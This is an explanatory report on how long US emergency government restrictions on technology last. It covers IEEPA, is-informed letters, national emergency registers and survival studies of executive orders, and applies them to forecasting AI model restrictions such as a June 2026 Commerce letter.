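# How Long Emergency Government Restrictions on Technology Last: Base Rates for Forecasting AI Orders

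## What an emergency restriction is and when it has ended

A sudden restriction is an executive-branch action that limits access to a named technology, product or supplier and takes effect within about 30 days of its announcement. Past targets include phone apps, computer chips, telecoms equipment and, since June 2026, AI models. The definition excludes laws passed by a legislature. It also excludes ordinary regulations, which in the United States usually go through months of public comment before they take effect.

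When an agency issues an emergency order against an AI system, the first day's news will mostly be statements by the agency and the company, and both have reasons to sound firm. Past orders are a better guide to how long the order will last and whether it will survive in court. To use them, a forecaster has to know which law the new order rests on, because the law determines who can lift it and whether it lapses if nobody does. The forecaster also has to decide what counts as the end of an order, since there is more than one reasonable definition.

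### The legal tools

Many US restrictions begin with a declared emergency. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, the president declares an emergency and must specify which other statutes the government will use to deal with it. Any power to restrict comes from those statutes, not from the Act itself. According to the text in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, the president can end the emergency by proclamation and Congress can end it by joint resolution. It also ends on its anniversary unless the president has published a notice in the preceding 90 days that it will continue.

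Congress added the yearly lapse because older emergencies had never ended. The Congressional Research Service's *National Emergency Powers* (2021) recounts how a Senate committee in the 1970s found four emergencies still in force, the oldest from 1933, and no process for ending any of them automatically. The lapse is a weak limit, because the president can renew an emergency with one notice that nobody else has to approve. It has also become harder for Congress to end an emergency itself. The original 1976 Act let the two houses do so without the president's signature, but a 1983 Supreme Court ruling effectively invalidated that kind of "legislative veto". In 1985 Congress switched to a joint resolution, which the president can veto and which then needs two thirds of both houses to pass. Each house must still meet every six months to consider a vote on ending the emergency.

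The power to restrict usually comes from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA). Casey and Rennack (2024), in *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act*, place it at the centre of the modern US sanctions regime. Under the U.S. Code's *International Emergency Economic Powers*, the president may block or prohibit a wide range of foreign transactions after declaring an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to national security, foreign policy or the economy. The source of the threat must be wholly or substantially outside the United States.

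Two limits on IEEPA matter for technology. Under an exception in the U.S. Code, the president may not use IEEPA against the import or export of "information or informational materials", whatever the format, apart from some exports that other law already controls. Challengers to a ban on an app or a chatbot could invoke that exception. The second limit dates from February 2026, when the Supreme Court held that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs, as the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026) explains. The ruling relied on the difference between taxing trade and prohibiting it, so it leaves the power to prohibit largely unchanged.

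An IEEPA restriction runs until the president revokes it, the underlying emergency ends, or a court intervenes. Even then, the government can still pursue penalties for violations that firms committed while the emergency was in force.

The US government can restrict technology exports without an emergency. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which goods, software and technology need an export licence. It normally publishes a rule, but it can also send an is-informed letter, which tells a single firm that it now needs a licence for certain exports. The letter can cover items that were previously uncontrolled, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS More Frequently Sending Is-Informed Letters, Lawyer Says* (2023), and a competitor selling something similar may not have received one. The recipient must apply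 for a licence before exporting to the parties BIS names, according to CM Trade Law's *BIS Issues Best Practices Guidance for Mitigating Export Diversion Risk* (2024). Under a BIS rule published in the Federal Register (2008), the firm may not complete even a shipment that was in transit when the notice arrived.

Commerce used this tool in June 2026 against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models from the US developer Anthropic. It is the fastest to use of the tools here and has the fewest built-in limits on how long it lasts. Commerce can withdraw a letter, grant licences or send a second letter with exemptions. If Commerce does nothing, the letter stays in force unless its text sets an end date.

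Supply-chain exclusion laws restrict what the government buys and uses. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 lets agencies exclude a supplier from federal contracts, or order its products removed from federal systems, because of supply-chain risk. A separate statute gives the Defense Department a similar power over national security systems. A supply-chain risk designation does not stop the public from using the product. It affects government users and the contractors who have to keep the product out of their government work. The designation does not need yearly renewal, and the officials who made it can rescind it.

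Some related Commerce rules also apply to private buyers. One restricts certain foreign hardware and software in connected vehicles. Under the eCFR's *"Is-informed" notices*, BIS can tell an individual importer or carmaker that it needs specific authorisation, or notify larger groups through a published notice. BIS's use of individual letters is therefore not limited to exports.

Title I of the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to accept federal contracts and put them ahead of other work, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). An agency that used this power to claim most of a data centre's capacity would leave ordinary customers short, so a priority order can act as a restriction without forbidding anything. The president can use Title I without declaring an emergency.

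The Defense Production Act expires unless Congress extends it. Most of its powers lapsed on 30 September 2025. A November 2025 law revived them until 30 January 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2025). The annual defence bill then moved the date to 30 September 2026 (February 2026 update of the same report). Congress moved it again, to 11 December 2026, in a stopgap funding act that the president signed on 2 September (Smith, *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11*, 2026).

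An order does not necessarily expire when the authority behind it does. When most of the Defense Production Act lapsed in 2025, agencies could not issue new priority-rated contracts, but they could arguably keep placing rated orders under contracts they had already awarded, according to Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*. A few sections of the act never lapse. One of them, as the legal blog Inside Government Contracts noted, is the statute on reviewing foreign investment, which presidents can use to block a foreign takeover of a technology company. A 2026 bill in the U.S. Congress would add a tighter time limit, allowing use of the powers to control general civilian distribution of a material for one year, plus an extension of up to 180 days.

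### Seven endings and two clocks

Legal duration is the time from the day an order takes effect to the day it is withdrawn, expires or is struck down. Effective duration is the time during which users or firms actually lose access. The two can differ by months, and how much they differ depends mainly on how the restriction ends:

- The government withdraws the order. Access usually returns soon afterwards, though a firm may need time to restart a service or may decide not to bother.
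- The order, or the emergency beneath it, reaches its end date without renewal.
- Another rule replaces it. In 2022 BIS sent is-informed letters to chip companies before its rule of 7 October put licence requirements on a host of chip exports to China. For a company whose products the rule also covered, the change of legal instrument brought no relief.
- Licences or exemptions eat away at it. Two weeks after the June 2026 letter to Anthropic, Commerce exempted certain trusted partners for Mythos 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The order stood, and some users had the model back.
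- The government announces that it will not enforce. The Trump administration did this with the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which extended export controls to the weights of AI models (the numbers a model learns in training). A rule in this state is still law, and cautious firms may go on obeying it.
- The government and the firm settle. The firm might pay a fine, accept monitoring or sell a business, and the agency then lifts the order. On paper this often looks like a plain withdrawal, so anyone coding past cases has to read beyond the final notice.
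- A court strikes the order down.

A government can also replace a restriction soon after a court ends it. When the Supreme Court ended the IEEPA tariffs, the administration imposed new ones under a different trade law within hours, according to the Leadership Now Project's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*. A forecast that the IEEPA tariffs would end was correct, even though importers who had planned on paying no tariff still faced one.

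Different ways of timing a restriction can give very different durations, as an invented case shows. On 1 March an agency sends a firm a letter barring foreign access to its AI model, Alder. The firm cannot tell foreign users from domestic ones, so it shuts Alder down for everyone. (Anthropic gave the same reason for disabling its models worldwide in June 2026.) On 15 March the agency exempts twenty hospitals. On 12 April it announces that it will not enforce the letter while it drafts a proper rule, and the firm restores general access that day. On 1 September the agency withdraws the letter.

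The legal duration is 184 days, but the effective duration is 42 days for the public and 14 for the hospitals. The order never applied to domestic users, yet they lost access for 42 days because of it. If a forecasting site had asked in March "Will the letter still be in force on 1 June?" and "Will the public be able to use Alder on 1 June?", the answer to both would have been yes, because the public regained access while the letter was still in force.

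The effective duration can also exceed the legal one. Suppose instead that a court strikes the letter down on 21 March, after 20 days, and the firm's lawyers advise it to keep Alder offline until the government's 60 days to appeal have passed. Access then returns on 20 May, and the effective duration is 80 days, four times the legal one.

### The stages of a court challenge

A challenger first has to pick the right court, which is harder than it sounds. Two groups of companies challenged the IEEPA tariffs, one in the federal district court in Washington (*Learning Resources*) and the other in the Court of International Trade in New York (*V.O.S. Selections*). Both won on the law, but the Supreme Court vacated the Washington decision because only the trade court had jurisdiction.

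The fastest relief is a temporary restraining order, which a judge can grant within hours or days, based on brief filings, to preserve the status quo until a full hearing. If the judge has not heard the government's side, the order lasts at most 14 days, though the judge can normally extend it once for the same period.

The court can next issue a preliminary injunction, which blocks the measure while the lawsuit continues. The challenger must show that it will probably win, that it will suffer harm that money cannot later repair, and that fairness to both sides and the public interest favour blocking the measure now. The last requirement tends to be the hardest to meet when challenging national security orders. A court that grants a preliminary injunction is only predicting who will win. Since a Supreme Court ruling in 2025, an injunction generally protects only the parties who sued, so if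 one customer of an AI company wins one, other customers may still be locked out.

The government can answer with a request for a stay, which suspends the lower court's ruling during an appeal. It can ask the judge who ruled against it, then the appeals court, then the Supreme Court. Once a stay is in place, the restriction applies again as though the challenger had not won. (Courts also use the word for an order that suspends the government's measure itself, so a headline saying that a court "granted a stay" can mean good news for either side.)

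A final judgment decides whether the measure is lawful. It may follow a trial, but in disputes over executive power the parties often agree on the facts and the judge rules on the law alone, which lawyers call summary judgment. Export controls are harder to challenge at this stage because Congress exempted actions under the Export Control Reform Act from the statute ordinarily used to attack agency decisions as arbitrary. Challengers therefore tend to argue that the agency exceeded its legal powers or violated the Constitution. A customer's lawsuit over the June 2026 letter includes the first of these arguments.

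The losing side can then appeal, and after that ask the Supreme Court to hear the case, which it may decline to do. Current Federal Tax Developments' *Supreme Court Invalidates Executive Tariffs Under IEEPA* shows that the government lost at every stage of the tariff litigation, from a preliminary injunction in Washington and summary judgment in the trade court to rulings by the full appeals court in the trade case and finally the Supreme Court. But the lower courts stayed their own rulings, as the Congressional Research Service notes, so the tariffs remained in force until 20 February 2026, more than a year after the president announced the first of them. Whether a court will rule against an order and whether a court will stop it therefore need separate forecasts.

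Under some statutes, challenges go straight to an appeals court. A supplier that agencies exclude under the 2018 supply-chain Act has 60 days from notice to file a petition with the federal appeals court in Washington. The supplier can't get a restraining order or preliminary injunction on this route, but it can ask the appeals judges for a stay of the exclusion on much the same grounds. The judges then review the decision on the agency's own record. Skipping the trial court removes a layer of litigation and the chance of quick relief from a single sympathetic judge.

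### Counting past cases

After choosing how to measure an order's duration, a forecaster can use past orders as data. The table uses five invented orders to illustrate the terms and the mistakes a forecaster can make. It gives each order's legal duration as of the day of data collection.

| Invented order | Days in force so far | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot order | 10 | Withdrawn |
| Phone-app order | 40 | Struck down by a court |
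| Drone order | 70 | Still in force |
| Chip order | 200 | Withdrawn when a formal rule replaced it |
| Router order | 400 | Still in force |

A base rate is how often an outcome occurred in comparable past cases. Two of the five orders ended within 60 days, so the base rate for that outcome is 40%. Courts have struck down one of the five so far, a base rate of 20%, but this could rise because they may still strike down the drone and router orders.

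Two of the five orders are censored cases, meaning that they were still in force when the data were collected, so only their minimum duration is known. The three finished orders lasted 83 days on average, but that figure is too low because it excludes orders that have lasted long enough to still be open, including the router order, the longest of the five. Counting the two open orders as if they had ended on the day of data collection raises the average to 144 days, which is still too low because neither has ended.

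A survival curve avoids the problem by showing the share of restrictions still in force after each length of time. Here it starts at 100% and falls to 80% on day 10 and 60% on day 40. After day 70 the share is uncertain, because the drone order is only 70 days old and nobody knows how long it will last. Just after day 200, the router order is still in force and the drone order may be too, so the share is either 20% or 40%. A standard statistical formula counts the drone order for its first 70 days and excludes it after that.

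The hazard is the chance that a restriction ends in the next period, given that it has lasted until now. One order in five ended in the first 30 days, a hazard of 20%. Four orders reached day 30 and one of them ended in the next 30 days, which makes 25%. The "given that" matters for anyone forecasting late. On the morning an order comes out, the 40% base rate for an end within 60 days is a sensible first guess. By day 45 it is the wrong number, since the two orders behind it had both ended by then. Only the drone, chip and router orders lasted that long, and none of them ended in the following 25 days. (Zero out of three is also far too little evidence for saying that the hazard had fallen to zero.)

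All these numbers depend on the reference class, the set of past cases chosen as comparable to the one being forecast. If this morning's order concerns an AI chatbot, perhaps only the chatbot and phone-app orders belong in the class, because both dealt with online services. The base rate for ending within 60 days then rises from 40% to 100%. The narrower class resembles the new case more closely, but it holds only two orders, and adding one that lasted longer than 60 days would lower the rate to 67%. The table may also leave out some orders, because an is-informed letter goes to one firm and may never become public, and a firm that complies quietly generates no lawsuit and little news. The letters that researchers can count are probably the ones someone contested, and these may well end sooner than the rest.

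## Registers of national emergencies

Is-informed letters can stay secret, but the National Emergencies Act requires the president to publish every declaration of emergency. The declarations are therefore a nearly complete record of how long presidents keep emergency powers available. The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, lists them in *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act*. The 24 June 2026 version has 91 entries, starting with the Iran hostage crisis in November 1979, and 53 of them (58%) were still in force. Two recent entries only amended older emergencies. Excluding them leaves 89 emergencies, 51 of them in force, and the durations below come from the dates of those 89.

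Most declarations invoke IEEPA. Casey and Rennack counted 77 such declarations for the Congressional Research Service by 1 September 2025, of which 46 (60%) were ongoing. In January 2024, their count was 69, of which 39 were ongoing.

President Trump declared 11 national emergencies between January 2025 and June 2026, more than four times the average rate from 1981 to January 2025. Presidents in that earlier period averaged about seven per four-year term, according to Yourish and Smart's *Trump far outpaces predecessors in calling national emergencies*, a New York Times analysis of the Brennan Center's data. The rate was already rising before 2025. George W. Bush declared 14 and Barack Obama 12 over eight years each, according to The Conference Board's *National Emergencies*, whereas Trump declared 13 in his first term and Joe Biden 11 in his four years. Seven of the latest 11 came in the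 first 18 days of Trump's second term, and the four since then amount to about three a year. All 11 were still in force in June 2026, which raises the share of emergencies in force from the 51% it would be without them.

### How long emergencies last

The 38 emergencies that have ended lasted a little under six and a half years on average, with a median of 3.1 years. Both figures leave out every emergency that is still running, including the one declared in 1979.

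Counting the open emergencies as if they had all ended in June 2026 raises the average to about 9.7 years. The Brennan Center published a similar figure, 9.6 years, in September 2019. According to its footnote, the figure covers only emergencies that had ended, but by the dates in the Center's own register, those lasted less than six years on average. The average for all 62 emergencies then listed, with the open ones counted up to that point, is about 9.4 years, so the footnote is probably wrong. Casey and Rennack write that IEEPA emergencies "often last nearly a decade".

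Even 9.7 years is too low, because the open emergencies are censored cases. A survival curve, which allows for that, gives these figures for the 89 emergencies:

| Time since declaration | Share still in force at the end of the period | Average chance of ending, per year |
|---|---|---|
| First year | 87% | 13% |
| Years 2 to 5 | 71% | about 5% |
| Years 6 to 10 | 63% | about 2.5% |

The curve falls to 50% at about 19 years. That median is uncertain because only 17 emergencies have reached that age, but the early part of the curve is based on many more cases. The hazard, shown in the last column, falls with age. An emergency that lasts a year will probably last a few more. Part of the reason is that emergencies with a narrow purpose end early, leaving those with broader purposes. The one President Bush declared after Hurricane Katrina, for example, lasted eight weeks.

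The curve also combines emergencies from four decades, during which presidents' habits changed. Half of the 20 emergencies declared in the 1990s had ended after about nine years. Nine of the 14 that George W. Bush declared are still in force, and the most recent of those nine is 18 years old.

### All emergencies declared, or those in force today

Looking only at the emergencies in force today makes emergencies seem longer than they usually are, because a longer emergency is more likely to be on the list on any given day. A 20-year emergency stays on the list for forty times as many days as a six-month one.

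The table shows how large the effect is for the 1990s by comparing the 20 emergencies that presidents declared in that decade with the 16 in force on 1 January 2000. Fourteen emergencies belong to both groups. The other two in force on that date are older ones concerning Iran and Libya.

| | Declared 1990–1999 | In force on 1 January 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of emergencies | 20 | 16 |
| Ended within four years | 7 (35%) | 1 (6%) |
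| Lasted more than ten years | 9 (45%) | 11 (69%) |
| Median total length | 9.1 years | 19 years |

The typical emergency in the second column lasted twice as long as the typical one in the first, although most of the cases are the same. The difference comes mainly from six emergencies that had already ended by 2000, none of which had lasted four years. (Some emergencies in each column are still open, but all of them have already run for more than 28 years, so the medians will not change when they end.)

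The first column is the better guide on the day a president declares a new emergency, but it exaggerates how often emergencies go away. Four of the seven short emergencies in that column ended because the president replaced them with a new emergency on the same subject. President Clinton declared an emergency over weapons proliferation in September 1993, replaced it a year later, and replaced the second one after less than seven weeks. The third is still in force.

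### The technology emergencies

Three emergencies matter most for technology restrictions. The register lists only the latest renewal of each, but renewals are yearly, so the number of renewals can be calculated from the dates.

| Subject | Declared | Renewals by June 2026 | Latest renewal in the register |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign information and communications technology (Executive Order 13873) | 15 May 2019 | 7 | 11 May 2026 |
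| Malicious cyber activity (Executive Order 13694) | 1 April 2015 | 11 | 24 March 2026 |
| US investment in sensitive technologies abroad (Executive Order 14105) | 9 August 2023 | 2 | 6 August 2025 |

Executive Order 13873 declared the broadest of the technology emergencies. It lets the Commerce Department block dealings in technology linked to foreign adversaries, and it is the legal basis for the connected-vehicle rules, as it was for the 2020 orders against TikTok and WeChat. Trump declared the emergency, Biden renewed it four times, and Trump has renewed it twice since returning to office. Obama declared the cyber emergency, which supports sanctions on hackers, and presidents of both parties have kept it in force. The investment emergency restricts Americans from financing certain technologies in "countries of concern". It is too recent to show much about how long such emergencies last,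 though it has remained in force after the president who declared it left office. Its third renewal was due by 9 August 2026.

A fourth technology emergency did end. Trump declared it in May 2020 over foreign equipment in the electricity grid. Biden suspended the order for 90 days on taking office. The Brennan Center found no later notice renewing or terminating the emergency, so it appears to have lapsed on its first anniversary.

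Presidents declared 22 emergencies between 2017 and the end of 2024. Six of those have ended, five of them within nine months of a president from the other party taking office. Biden terminated Trump's emergencies over the southern border and the International Criminal Court, and let two others lapse. Trump terminated Biden's emergency over the West Bank on his first day back, and within three weeks he had declared new emergencies over the border and the court. With so few cases this is weak evidence, but it suggests that a change of party matters more than the yearly renewal deadline, at least for emergencies that the two parties disagree about. The cyber emergency has stayed in force through three changes of party.

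### Why Congress almost never ends an emergency

Presidents terminated 32 of the 38 emergencies that have ended. Another five expired without a renewal, and Congress ended one.

Renewal takes very little effort. A single notice in January 2026 extended five emergencies, as AILA's *President Trump Issues Continuation of Multiple National Emergencies* (2026) records. The notices mostly repeat the original finding. One published in the Federal Register (2026) in September 2026 extended the 2018 emergency over foreign interference in elections for another year, on the grounds that the threat continued. Even a missed deadline may not matter much. According to the Brennan Center, a 1995 emergency over Iran technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because the renewal came late, yet the register still lists it as one continuous emergency.

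Ending an emergency is much harder for Congress, because the president who can veto its resolution is usually the one who declared or renewed the emergency. In February 2019 Trump declared an emergency at the southern border to pay for a wall that Congress had refused to fund. The House voted 245 to 182 to end it, and the Senate agreed by 59 to 41, with 12 Republicans in favour. Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House vote to override him failed at 248 to 181, 38 votes short of two thirds. Both houses passed a second resolution that September, and he vetoed that too. The emergency lasted until Biden ended it on his first day in office.

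The exception is the COVID-19 emergency, which Trump declared in March 2020 and Congress ended with a resolution that Biden signed on 10 April 2023. The White House had already announced that it would let the emergency end on 11 May, so the resolution brought the date forward by only a month. The case is therefore weak evidence that Congress would end an emergency that a president wants to keep.

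It also did not involve IEEPA. Casey and Rennack note that until 2023, Congress had never tried to terminate an IEEPA emergency. It had often directed presidents to use IEEPA for new sanctions. Many members of Congress supported the measures, so a lack of votes only partly explains why Congress did not end these emergencies. On the evidence so far, a forecaster should put the chance that Congress ends an IEEPA emergency against the president's wishes in any given year well below 1%.

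A change in the law could make these base rates obsolete. In testimony to a Senate committee, Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center proposed that emergencies end after 30 days unless Congress approves them, and that Congress also have to approve each renewal (*Restoring Congressional Oversight Over Emergency Powers*, 2024). An emergency would then end if Congress did nothing, whereas now the president can continue it. Several bills contain the idea. Diamond (2026), in *One Emergency After Another*, considers reform unlikely for now because Trump would almost certainly veto it.

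### Emergencies outlast the measures taken under them

The main weakness of these figures for forecasting is that they measure how long the legal authority lasts, while the president can change or revoke the restrictions under it at any time. They therefore work best as a rough upper limit on how long restrictions last. If an AI order rests on a new IEEPA emergency, there is perhaps a 13% chance that the emergency will end within a year, which would also end the order unless the president declares a replacement. The order could also end in any of the other ways while the emergency continues. The register offers no direct evidence about how long is-informed letters last, since they don't require an emergency.

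Some emergencies remain in force after nearly all the measures taken under them have ended. In May 2014 Obama ended the substantive provisions of a 2003 emergency over Iraq but kept the emergency itself, and presidents have renewed it every year since, most recently in May 2026. Trump renewed his trade-deficit emergency in March 2026, a month after the Supreme Court ruled against the tariffs he had imposed under it.

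Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI amended the cyber emergency that Obama had declared eight years earlier. Trump revoked the AI order on 20 January 2025, less than 15 months later, but in March 2026 he renewed the cyber emergency for another year.

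## Statistical studies of how long executive orders survive

A forecaster also needs figures on how long emergency measures last, because emergencies can outlast them. Political scientists have mostly studied executive orders, the written directives in which a president tells federal agencies how to carry out the law. Presidents have formally revoked only about a quarter of the roughly 6,500 orders issued between 1937 and January 2021, even though any later president can cancel one with a signature. Commentators have called the orders "swift, powerful, and easily reversed", as Foster recounts in *Persistent unilateral action*.

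### The Cox model and Thrower's results

In *To Revoke or Not Revoke?*, Thrower (2017) used the orders that presidents revoked between 1937 and 2013 to study why some orders last longer than others. Her data have one entry per order per year, so she could test characteristics that change after signing, such as the party of the current president, as well as those fixed at signing, such as the order's legal basis.

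Thrower used a Cox model, which multiplies a baseline hazard by a hazard ratio for each characteristic. The baseline depends only on an order's age and can rise or fall in any pattern. A hazard ratio of 0.8 means the hazard is 20% lower at every age.

Each time a president revokes an order, the calculation compares it with the other orders still in force at the same age. If orders signed under divided government (when the president's party does not control both houses of Congress) make up 40% of the orders at risk of revocation but only 35% of those revoked, the hazard ratio is about 0.8. Orders still in force when the data end (censored cases) are included in these comparisons until then.

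Thrower argued that orders signed under divided government last longer because they contain more compromise, which leaves later presidents less to object to. According to anonymous study notes on Knowt, *Thrower 2017 AJPS- To Revoke or Not Revoke*, the hazard is 20% lower for these orders, 30% lower for orders based on a recent statute and 24% lower for foreign policy orders. The notes are a weak source. They give no figure for the higher risk under a president of the opposing party, and they are inconsistent about the effect of a president's approval rating. Even if the 20% figure is right, the effect is modest. If 60% of ordinary orders survive to a given age, about 66% of orders with the lower hazard would.

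A later manuscript, *Between Two Fires*, relates revocation to presidential approval and party control of the current Congress. It covers 2,951 non-ceremonial orders from 1955 to 2013. The average chance of revocation was 1.1% a year. The odds of revocation were 86% lower when the current president faced divided government than when the president's party held both houses, and 83% lower when 46% of the public disapproved of the president than when 28% did.

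Timing probably explains some of the 86%. Presidents revoke many orders soon after taking over from the other party, when they often have a friendly Congress. For example, George W. Bush revoked 25 of Bill Clinton's orders in his first year. The model in *Between Two Fires* allows for a steady trend over a presidency, but that would not fully capture a burst of revocations at the start.

### One decision counted 360 times

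*Executive Action that Lasts* (Lowande and Poznansky, 2024) corrected Thrower's data and extended them to January 2021. Lowande and Poznansky found 20 revocations missing from her data and 65 orders attributed to the wrong revoking president, mostly because the data recorded events by year and presidents change partway through a year. Like Thrower, they counted only formal revocations, although the official tables use "superseded" and "nullified" almost interchangeably with "revoked". Including orders with those two labels would have added 45 cases.

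Correcting the errors left Thrower's results broadly similar, but the choice of control variables mattered far more. By adding or removing controls, Lowande and Poznansky could make the effect of each main political variable positive, negative or statistically insignificant. The most robust result was that presidents revoke more orders issued by earlier presidents they disagree with.

The results are fragile partly because a Cox model treats revocations as separate events, and many are not. In 1986 a single order by Ronald Reagan revoked more than 360 earlier ones, about 23% of the revocations in Thrower's data. The White House described them as obsolete or inactive. When Thrower left that order out as a check, her main effects weakened. The finding about opposing presidents is therefore reliable enough to use in forecasting, but the 20% figure for divided government is suggestive at most.

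### Orders whose results are hard to undo

Lowande and Poznansky's own argument is that presidents have less reason to revoke an order if revoking it would change little. They counted an order's results as hard to undo if it did any of the following:

- gave up something the government could not recover, such as land or a secret;
- moved or altered property;
- assigned property or people to a specific purpose, such as a military deployment.

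A computer search for set phrases in the titles classified 63% of the orders. The two researchers classified the rest by hand, without seeing the date or the president's name. When they independently classified the same sample of 200 orders, they agreed on 88.5% of them. About 41% of all orders fell into the hard-to-undo group.

Presidents revoked 21% of the hard-to-undo orders and 30% of the others. To study the role of politics, Lowande and Poznansky then switched from the Cox model to estimating the chance that an order is revoked during the next presidential term. That chance averaged 11% and was about 4.5 percentage points higher if the next president came from the other party. For hard-to-undo orders alone, they could not tell whether a change of party raised or lowered the chance.

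The difference between the two groups was statistically uncertain, which weakens this evidence. The table gives the chances of revocation implied by the coefficients of the paper's simplest model, which has no control variables. The table covers orders signed while one party held the presidency and both houses of Congress.

| Situation in the next term | Easier to undo | Hard to undo |
|---|---|---|
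| President from the other party, unified government | 28% | 14% |
| President from the other party, divided government | 19% | 8% |
| President from the same party, unified government | 8% | 3% |
| President from the same party, divided government | 15% | 5% |

Under unified government, a change of party raises the chance of revocation by 20 percentage points for easy-to-undo orders and by about 10 for hard-to-undo ones, but it more than triples the chance for both. Hard-to-undo orders are safer overall, but it is much less clear that they are better protected against a change of party.

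Lowande and Poznansky's classification is also awkward for forecasting technology restrictions because it could classify two orders differently even if they cut off the same foreign buyer. Their title search counts "imposing sanctions", "blocking property" and "prohibiting certain transactions" as signs that an order is hard to undo, although a president can lift sanctions with a signature. It counts "continuing the regulation of exports" as a sign that an order is easy to undo. It is probably better to ask what effects would remain after a restriction was lifted. A president can cancel a licence requirement and let exports resume, but cannot easily reunite a company with a US business it had to sell.

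### What formal revocation misses

Presidents do not have to revoke orders that no longer matter, so many orders remain formally in force but have no effect. Other orders never achieve their purpose. In January 2009 Barack Obama ordered the Guantánamo Bay prison closed within a year, but it stayed open, in part because evidence obtained by coercion made it hard to try the detainees and other countries were reluctant to take them. Anyone counting formal revocations would still record the order as lasting until Donald Trump reversed it.

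An order's effects can also continue after it is revoked. Obama's 2015 order recalled certain military equipment from local police forces, which returned all of it within six months. The Defense Department then scrapped much of it. Trump revoked the order in 2017, but Lowande and Poznansky found that the revocation had no practical effect on the distribution of surplus equipment.

Amendments are common too. *Between Two Fires* reports that presidents altered half of the orders issued between 1949 and 2013. They revoked 31%, amended 21% and superseded 9%, with some orders in more than one group. These labels are unreliable, since 45% of the supersessions that made a real difference amounted to revocations and 55% to amendments. For a technology restriction, an amendment that exempts most users could matter more than a formal revocation a year later.

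### From routine orders to sudden restrictions

Most of the orders in these studies are routine. They delegate a reporting duty, adjust pay or set aside public land, and nobody has much reason to fight them. A sudden restriction on a technology immediately harms a company that can sue, lobby or negotiate, so 1.1% a year is a poor estimate of the hazard for such an order.

The data also leave out many relevant measures, such as the June 2026 letter to Anthropic and the AI Diffusion Rule, because they were not executive orders. Yearly data cannot distinguish a restriction that lasted three weeks from one that lasted ten months, and Lowande and Poznansky's main analysis covers only revocations in the next presidential term. None of these studies can be used to predict whether an order will survive its first 60 days.

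These studies are more useful for questions about years. The finding on opposing presidents probably applies here too, since it agrees with the pattern in the register of emergencies. The finding on legal authority is less useful because *Between Two Fires*, following Thrower's approach, counts a statute as recent only if Congress passed it within the year before the order. A new order under IEEPA, which dates from 1977, would not count as relying on a recent statute, though it might last longer because it is a foreign policy order.

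### Two AI orders

Biden's AI order, Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023, lasted 448 days before Trump revoked it. Biden signed it under divided government, and it consisted mostly of instructions to agencies, so it would probably count as easier to undo. In Lowande and Poznansky's simplest model, such an order has about a 20% chance of being revoked once a president from the other party takes office with a friendly Congress.

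There is reason to think the 20% forecast was too low, although one revocation does not refute it. Trump overturned 78 of Biden's orders on his first day back in office, according to a student review at Bowdoin College. He revoked eleven of Obama's on taking office in 2017, and Obama revoked nine of Bush's in 2009. Neither Thrower's data nor Lowande and Poznansky's include the 2025 revocations. If the next president from the other party revokes orders on the scale Trump did in 2025, the 28% in the table is also too low. For a prominent AI order that the two parties disagree about, a 50% or higher chance of revocation seems reasonable after a change of party.

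The second order shows that an order's formal survival can reveal little about its effect. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an order aimed at state AI laws. It directs federal agencies to act against those laws but does not itself override any of them, as Baker Botts' *March 2026 federal deadlines that will reshape the AI regulatory landscape* explains. On 9 January 2026 the attorney general set up a task force to sue states. The order also directs the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws conflict with the president's policy, according to the Institute for Law & AI.

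Other parts moved slowly. By late April, agencies had not completed or publicly announced three steps due on 11 March, including a list of "onerous" state laws, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* newsletter. But that month the Justice Department (2026) intervened on the side of Elon Musk's company xAI, which had sued to block a Colorado law on discrimination by AI systems. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* describes this as the administration's first litigation against state AI regulation. The judge soon paused the case at the joint request of xAI, the department and Colorado's attorney general, because state legislators might change the law.

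In June, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported no indication that the White House had carried out its threats to sue over a state's AI law or withhold money. That overlooks the Colorado case, although the government had joined a company's lawsuit there rather than filing its own. States had introduced more AI bills than the year before.

The order was still in place in late October 2026, according to Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*, and Congress had not passed a law overriding state AI rules. In May, Colorado had replaced its law with a narrower one that takes effect on 1 January 2027, and litigation over what remained continued. If federal pressure contributed to that change, revoking the order would not reverse it, because Colorado's legislators would have to pass the old provisions again.

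### When Congress changes hands in January 2027

Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but Trump remains president until January 2029, so the most reliable predictor of revocation, a president from the other party, will not change before then. According to the figures in *Between Two Fires*, an opposing Congress makes revocation less likely, because it can respond to a large policy change by holding hearings, passing laws or obstructing nominations. Thrower told the Hoover Institution in an interview that Congress has more reason to make the president look bad under divided government. Taken literally, the figures imply that orders in force in January 2027 should last longer than they would have under a Republican Congress.

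The prediction applies only weakly to Trump's own AI orders. It assumes that revoking an order moves policy away from what Congress wants, but a Democratic Congress would be unlikely to punish Trump for withdrawing an order it disliked. The estimated effects are also smallest when a president would gain little in policy from a revocation, as is usual with his own orders. The change in Congress is therefore little reason to raise or lower the estimated chance that he revokes one before 2029. Amendments are more likely to continue as before, since divided government had no detectable effect on them.

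Orders that Trump signs after the change to divided government may be slightly safer in the long run. Under a Democratic president and Congress in the next term, the simplest model gives an easier-to-undo order a 20% chance of revocation if Trump signed it under divided government and 28% if he signed it earlier. Both numbers are probably too low, given the mass revocation of 2025. For forecasts beyond 20 January 2029, which party wins the 2028 presidential election matters much more than when Trump signed the order.

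## How often courts stop executive actions, and how fast

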